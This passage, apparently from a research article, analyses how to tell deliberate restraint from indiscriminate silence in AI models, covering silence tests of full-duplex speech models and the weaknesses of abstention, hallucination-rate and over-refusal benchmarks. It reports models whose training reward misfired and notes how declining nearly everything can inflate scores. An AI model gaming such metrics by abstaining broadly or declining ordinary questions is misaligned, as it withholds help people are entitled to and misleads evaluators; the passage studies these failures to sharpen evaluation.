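criterion = −½ × [z(wanted stops) + z(unwanted stops)]

A higher sensitivity means better discrimination, and a positive criterion means a bias against stopping. The same calculation works for question answering, where the model should stay silent when its answer would be wrong. In the opening example, sensitivity is 2.36 for the selective model and zero for the random model.

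Hu and colleagues also ran a *silence test*. In each of 40 dialogues, the user asks one question, the model answers, and then the user says nothing for 100 seconds. The table gives the share of dialogues in which the model started speaking again and how long it spoke on average.

| Model | Wanted stops | Unwanted stops | Sensitivity | Criterion | Spoke in the silence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
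| Lychee-FD, original | 85.3% | 50.5% | 1.04 | −0.53 | 2.5%, 0.4 s |
| Lychee-FD, group-normalised training | 61.3% | 0.3% | 2.86 | 1.14 | 100%, 45.8 s |
| Lychee-FD, window likelihood | 95.9% | 12.8% | 2.87 | −0.30 | 0%, 0 s |
| Moshika, original | 47.2% | 27.1% | 0.53 | 0.34 | 94.6%, 13.4 s |
| Moshika, group-normalised training | 59.4% | 40.7% | 0.47 | 0 | 100%, 52.4 s |

Kyutai trained and released both versions of Moshika. The model's response to interruptions improved by 12 percentage points, but unwanted stops rose by almost 14 points and sensitivity did not improve, so the training had mainly made the model more likely to stop. A test that measured only its response to interruptions would have missed this.

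Lychee-FD shows why the silence test is needed. The reward in its group-normalised training depended only on the two seconds after the user spoke, but training used it to reinforce every decision in the response, including when to start talking. The trained model answered questions the user had never asked and repeated itself. When Hu and colleagues applied the reward only to decisions made while the model was speaking, the model no longer talked into the silence. Their own method, *window likelihood*, calculates the probability of stopping within the two seconds and trains on it directly. It reduced both kinds of error, although it trained on eight times as many distinct examples as the group-normalised version.

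A model that never speaks can't fail a silence test. After one form of training, another model, Freeze-Omni, gave no answer in 34 of the 40 dialogues, which left only six for the test. It did not speak again in any of those six, but that result is compatible with a true rate of speaking again as high as 46%. For a model that was tested on all 40 and stayed quiet in each, the upper limit is 8.8%.

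#### Whether a quiet model reacted at all

In a conversation, a model may also need to speak without being asked, for instance to correct a mistake. In *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 spoken monologues and varied one sentence in each, making it neutral, a direct question to the model, a false claim or an announcement of something dangerous, among other conditions. They shortened the pauses between words so that the model could not simply wait for a gap.

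Their main measurements are of Moshi (Moshika's model family) and PersonaPlex, which emit a text token every 80 milliseconds. When the model has no word to say, it emits a padding token. The probability of a non-padding token therefore shows how close a quiet model came to speaking. The table gives the share of trials in which the model began to speak within four seconds, and the average change in that probability over the first two seconds.

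| The user's sentence | Moshi spoke | PersonaPlex spoke | Moshi, change in probability | PersonaPlex, change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7% | 10% | | |
| Direct question | 15% | 34% | +0.13 | +0.07 |
| Neutral, then 1.5 seconds of silence | 12% | 83% | +0.06 | +0.30 |
| False claim | 8% | 7% | −0.03 | −0.02 |

Neither Moshi nor PersonaPlex came closer to speaking after a false claim than after a neutral sentence, so they were not holding back a correction at the last moment. Dangerous plans also had little effect. Moshi spoke in 10% of those trials and PersonaPlex in 16%.

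This conclusion depends on the neutral sentence. A third model, Raon-SpeechChat, spoke after 41% of the false claims, more than any other model tested, but it also spoke after 42% of the neutral sentences because it talked almost continuously.

Peng and colleagues then tested whether the models were silent because they lacked an opportunity or permission to speak. When the user paused for 1.5 seconds, PersonaPlex spoke far more often, but no more often after false claims (79%) than after neutral sentences (83%). Moshi did somewhat better, speaking after 21% of false claims and 12% of neutral sentences. Asking the models in advance to interrupt if the user said anything wrong made almost no difference.

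In Peng and colleagues' equivalent of a forced-answer test, the user stopped talking for ten seconds. When the models replied to a false claim, only 14% of Moshi's replies and 15% of PersonaPlex's challenged it. When they replied to a dangerous plan, 4% and 7% of their replies contained a warning. So the user usually hadn't missed a useful correction when the models stayed silent. Peng and colleagues don't establish whether the models fail to detect the problem or detect it without acting on it. Measuring the probability of speech can't distinguish these explanations, since it would be low in either case.

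### What the benchmarks measure

AbstentionBench mainly reports *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model that never answered would score 100%. Kirichenko and colleagues chose recall because the models they tested rarely abstained on questions with answers, but a model trained with a silence reward may do so more often.

They also report F1, which combines recall with *precision* (the share of abstentions that were warranted), but a model that always abstains can still outscore a careful one. If half the questions have no answer, always abstaining gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, for an F1 of 67%. A careful model with a precision of 90% and a recall of 50% gets 64%.

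In the 2025 results, GPT-4o and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did best on average, but no model led on every dataset. The judge's 88% accuracy limits what the benchmark can measure. If the judge mislabels answers and abstentions at the same rate, a model that never abstained would appear to abstain 12% of the time.

#### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience asks 6,000 difficult factual questions, and its prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, count the correct answers c, partly correct answers p, incorrect answers i and abstentions a, and calculate two main scores:

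net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

They point out that a model that never answered would have a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models at launch. They consider this a minor problem because every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

The hallucination rate has a bigger weakness, because random silence lowers it. In the opening example, the rate is 100% for a model that answers everything, 48.3% for the random model and 28.6% for the selective model, so random silence alone cuts the rate by about half. For a model that is usually wrong, random silence improves the net score too. If 20% of answers are right, staying silent on a random 30% of questions raises the score from −60 to −42.

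The leading models score well above the score for silence. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports results for an October 2026 version with the easiest questions removed. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable also has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score and accuracy imply that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, a hallucination rate of nearly 70%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

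A program that never answered would still rank highly among small models. In *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026), Artificial Analysis describes knowledge as a relative strength of that model. It scores −2, ahead of two larger models at −6 and −11, but the silent program would score higher than all three.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the 2-billion-parameter MiniCPM5 attempts only 29% of the questions and answers 8% of all questions correctly, for a net score of −12. About 28% of its attempts are therefore correct. If it abstained at random, it would also get about 28% right when answering every question, yet the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 gets only 16% right. The small model probably abstains somewhat more often on questions it would get wrong, but only a forced-answer test could show how much more often.

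The 1-billion-parameter version is a more extreme case. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives it a score of −1, the best in its size class, and calls its habit of declining most questions "an honest posture". On the earlier *AA-Omniscience* results page, the non-reasoning variant had a hallucination rate of 1%, the lowest of any model. If both figures describe the same variant, it got at most about 1% of the questions right and declined nearly all the others. The same scores could come from good judgement by a model that knows almost none of the answers, or from a habit of declining anything that looks difficult.

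#### Over-refusal sets

Tests of over-refusal have the opposite weakness, because a model that answers everything gets a perfect score. They count how often a model refuses requests that sound harmful but aren't, such as how to kill a process on a computer. They are therefore informative only alongside requests that the model should refuse. Artificial Analysis designed its Safety Index to balance the two. The index combines four public evaluations with a test of whether refusals hold up against common attempts to get around them.

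Over-refusal sets help detect silence that has spread from difficult questions to ordinary requests. They can't replace the tests above, because a model that can answer harmless requests may still be wrong to answer a question about an obscure fact.

### What to report

A silence-reward experiment needs at least the following results, each for the model before and after training.

| Result | Consistent with restraint | Warning sign |
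|---|---|---|
| Rewards, answer threshold and accuracy when answering everything | Starting accuracy above the threshold | Starting accuracy below it |
| Number of right, wrong and silent responses | Wrong answers fall much more than right ones | Both fall in proportion |
| Silent responses by cause | Nearly all are deliberate abstentions | Many come from truncation, parsing or filters |
| Forced accuracy on silent prompts | Low for both the original and the trained model | High for either |
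| Matched pairs handled correctly | Well above 25% | 25% or less |
| Error at the same coverage | Below random silence and a confidence threshold on the original model | No better than random silence |
| Answer probability on prompts the model can and can't answer | Clearly different | Near zero for both |
| Results on a new task, at a later checkpoint and over at least three seeds | Similar each time | Restraint in only some of them |
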